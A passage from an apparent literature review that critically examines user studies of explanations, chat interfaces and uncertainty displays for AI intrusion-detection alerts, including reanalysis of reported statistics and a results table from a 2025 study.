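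RSR fell from 0.57 to 0.29, which shows that people who had been right often abandoned their answer after using the dashboard. Yet overall acceptance of wrong verdicts apparently stayed the same. Both can be true if the dashboard also led other people to reject a wrong verdict they had first accepted, or if the groups' first judgments differed. An explanation may therefore expose some mistakes and hide others. Counting all changes in both directions would show how far the two effects cancelled out.

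The paper's statistical tests probably make the results look more certain than they are. For RSR, the averages and standard deviations give a test statistic of about 10 for 57 people, but the paper reports 38.26, which would fit a test that counted each person about four times. A value of 10 would still be significant, so the general fall in self-reliance is credible. But the test compares all three groups at once, so it doesn't show whether the dashboard and the chat differ from each other. With 19 people per group and standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.29, the difference between those two could be due to chance.

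Participants rated the chat slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90), trust (4.23 against 4.20) and their understanding of the detector (3.78 against 3.68), but they made no better decisions with the chat. This is a good reason not to choose an interface by asking users which they prefer. It also limits what the interviews in Oslo and the survey by Rastogi and colleagues can establish.

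Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the verdicts easier to accept, so people checked the evidence less. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), which compared a chat assistant with a dashboard for predictions about patients, gives this some indirect support. Participants liked being able to ask questions in ordinary language, but in their comments they sometimes confused the language model with the classifier that had made the prediction. Someone who makes this mistake may take a well-written answer as a sign that the classifier is reliable. The comments don't show how often this confusion leads to wrong decisions, and that rate may differ for security alerts.

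Interfaces can also make people think before they accept the detector's verdict, for example by withholding it until they have given their own. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such measures, which are called cognitive forcing functions. But Singh and colleagues cite evidence that delaying a recommendation can lead people, especially experienced analysts who distrust AI, to rely on it too little.

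### Errors made with high confidence

An uncertainty display can warn an analyst about a mistake only if the estimated uncertainty is high. Suppose an experiment has 14 correct verdicts and six wrong ones, and four of the correct verdicts and three of the wrong ones have low confidence. An analyst who rejects every low-confidence verdict catches three mistakes but also discards four correct verdicts. That makes 13 correct decisions, one fewer than if the analyst had accepted every verdict.

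The person would do better to check those seven low-confidence alerts carefully. If the checks always succeed, the person makes 17 correct decisions. The other three mistakes remain however accurately the person reads the display, because confidence alone can't distinguish them from the ten correct high-confidence verdicts.

Singh and colleagues deliberately chose false alarms and missed attacks in which the detector had low confidence, so their results don't cover confident errors. Nguyen and colleagues included both confident errors and low-confidence correct verdicts to prevent participants from relying on confidence alone. However, their reliance measures combine all six errors, so we can't tell whether participants were better at catching the low-confidence ones.

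Comparing analysts' trust with the model's confidence doesn't show whether they catch its mistakes. In a pilot described by Rastogi and colleagues, analysts handled ten alerts with either basic explanations or explanations adapted to their role and the urgency of the alert. Their trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with the adapted explanations and 64% with the basic ones. The average time per alert was 3.3 minutes with the adapted explanations, down from 4.1. The paper doesn't state how many analysts took part. More importantly, this measure counts it as a success when an analyst trusts a confidently wrong verdict. To test whether trust is well calibrated, researchers have to compare it with whether the model was right.

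An explanation could expose a confident error if it led the analyst to check a fact that the detector didn't have. If the detector confidently mistakes the earlier backup script for password guessing and the explanation is "high login rate", an analyst who only checks whether that sounds like password guessing will accept the verdict, but one who looks up the source address will find a backup server and close the alert.

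In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts used outside information, namely the database of machines and the scanner's identifier, to explain why a vulnerability scan was harmless. The traffic really was a scan, so attributing the alarm to the number of ports contacted would have been accurate and would have made the alarm look more convincing. For errors like this one, a record of what the source machine normally does may be more useful than a longer list of feature contributions.

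### Uncertainty and explanations together

To find out whether combining uncertainty estimates with explanations helps analysts, an experiment has to compare detectors that show an uncertainty estimate, an explanation, both or neither (a factorial design). No such experiment on intrusion alerts appears to have been published. The closest available study, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), tested three of these four conditions.

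Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in security. They classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Each alert came with a recommendation from an AI assistant in one of four styles, and each person saw four alerts in each style:

- The confidence style showed probability bars and colours.
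- The rationale style gave two or three sentences of reasons.
- The counterfactual style described what would change the recommendation and sometimes let people adjust the conditions.
- The hybrid style showed a confidence bar and let people open a rationale beneath it.

| Style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
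| Rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

Accuracy was significantly higher with the hybrid style than with confidence or a rationale alone, and the hybrid style took little extra time. This is the best evidence so far that confidence and explanations can be more useful together. But accuracy wasn't significantly higher than with the counterfactual style, which suggests that a richer explanation might work about as well without a confidence bar.

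We can't tell from the published results how the effects of confidence and rationales combine, because they don't include a condition with neither display. Accuracy was 65% with confidence alone, 71% with a rationale alone, and 82% with both, so adding confidence to a rationale raised accuracy by 11 percentage points. If confidence has the same effect without a rationale, accuracy with neither display should be 54%. If it is 60%, confidence alone adds only five points, and the two displays reinforce each other. If it is 50%, confidence alone adds 15 points, and the benefits partly overlap. If it is 70%, confidence alone lowers accuracy by five points.

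The results also don't show whether people caught the assistant's mistakes, because the paper doesn't report how often the assistant's recommendations were wrong or give separate results for those cases. If the recommendations were right 82% of the time, a display that led people to always follow them would produce the same accuracy as the hybrid style.

Two of the other measures show less than their names suggest. Rajhans describes the 23% of changed decisions in the hybrid style as "justified", but the definition counts every change of mind after reading an explanation, including changes from right to wrong. "Trust calibration" rose from 54.2 for confidence to 77.9 for the hybrid style, but the score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust the system, so it would rise just as much if they came to trust wrong recommendations.

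The assistant's recommendations came from a fixed template based on a language model, so the confidence bars may not have behaved like a neural detector's uncertainty estimates. The groups of alerts were also small, so Rajhans is right to present the resulting design guidelines as preliminary. Consistent with the drone experiment, novices tended to accept the written rationales uncritically.

Showing analysts both uncertainty estimates and explanations could plausibly help or do harm. High uncertainty might prompt an analyst to read an explanation critically, and the explanation might then show which measurement to check. But a convincing explanation might lead the analyst to disregard the uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues raise the related concern that a coherent account of an alert can make its uncertainty less noticeable unless the interface shows it explicitly. Average accuracy could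 stay the same if both effects occurred, so a study would need to report correct verdicts, uncertain errors and confident errors separately.

The share of wrong verdicts in an experiment may also affect how people behave. In the drone study, a participant who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time. In the earlier example of a network with a million flows a day, only 9% of alerts are real. Analysts who see that many false alarms may distrust the detector, and their main mistake may be dismissing real attacks. An explanation that makes them more willing to accept its verdicts would then help with the rare real alerts but waste time on the false ones. None of these experiments varied the share of false alarms, so the over-reliance they found may not carry over to a working SOC.
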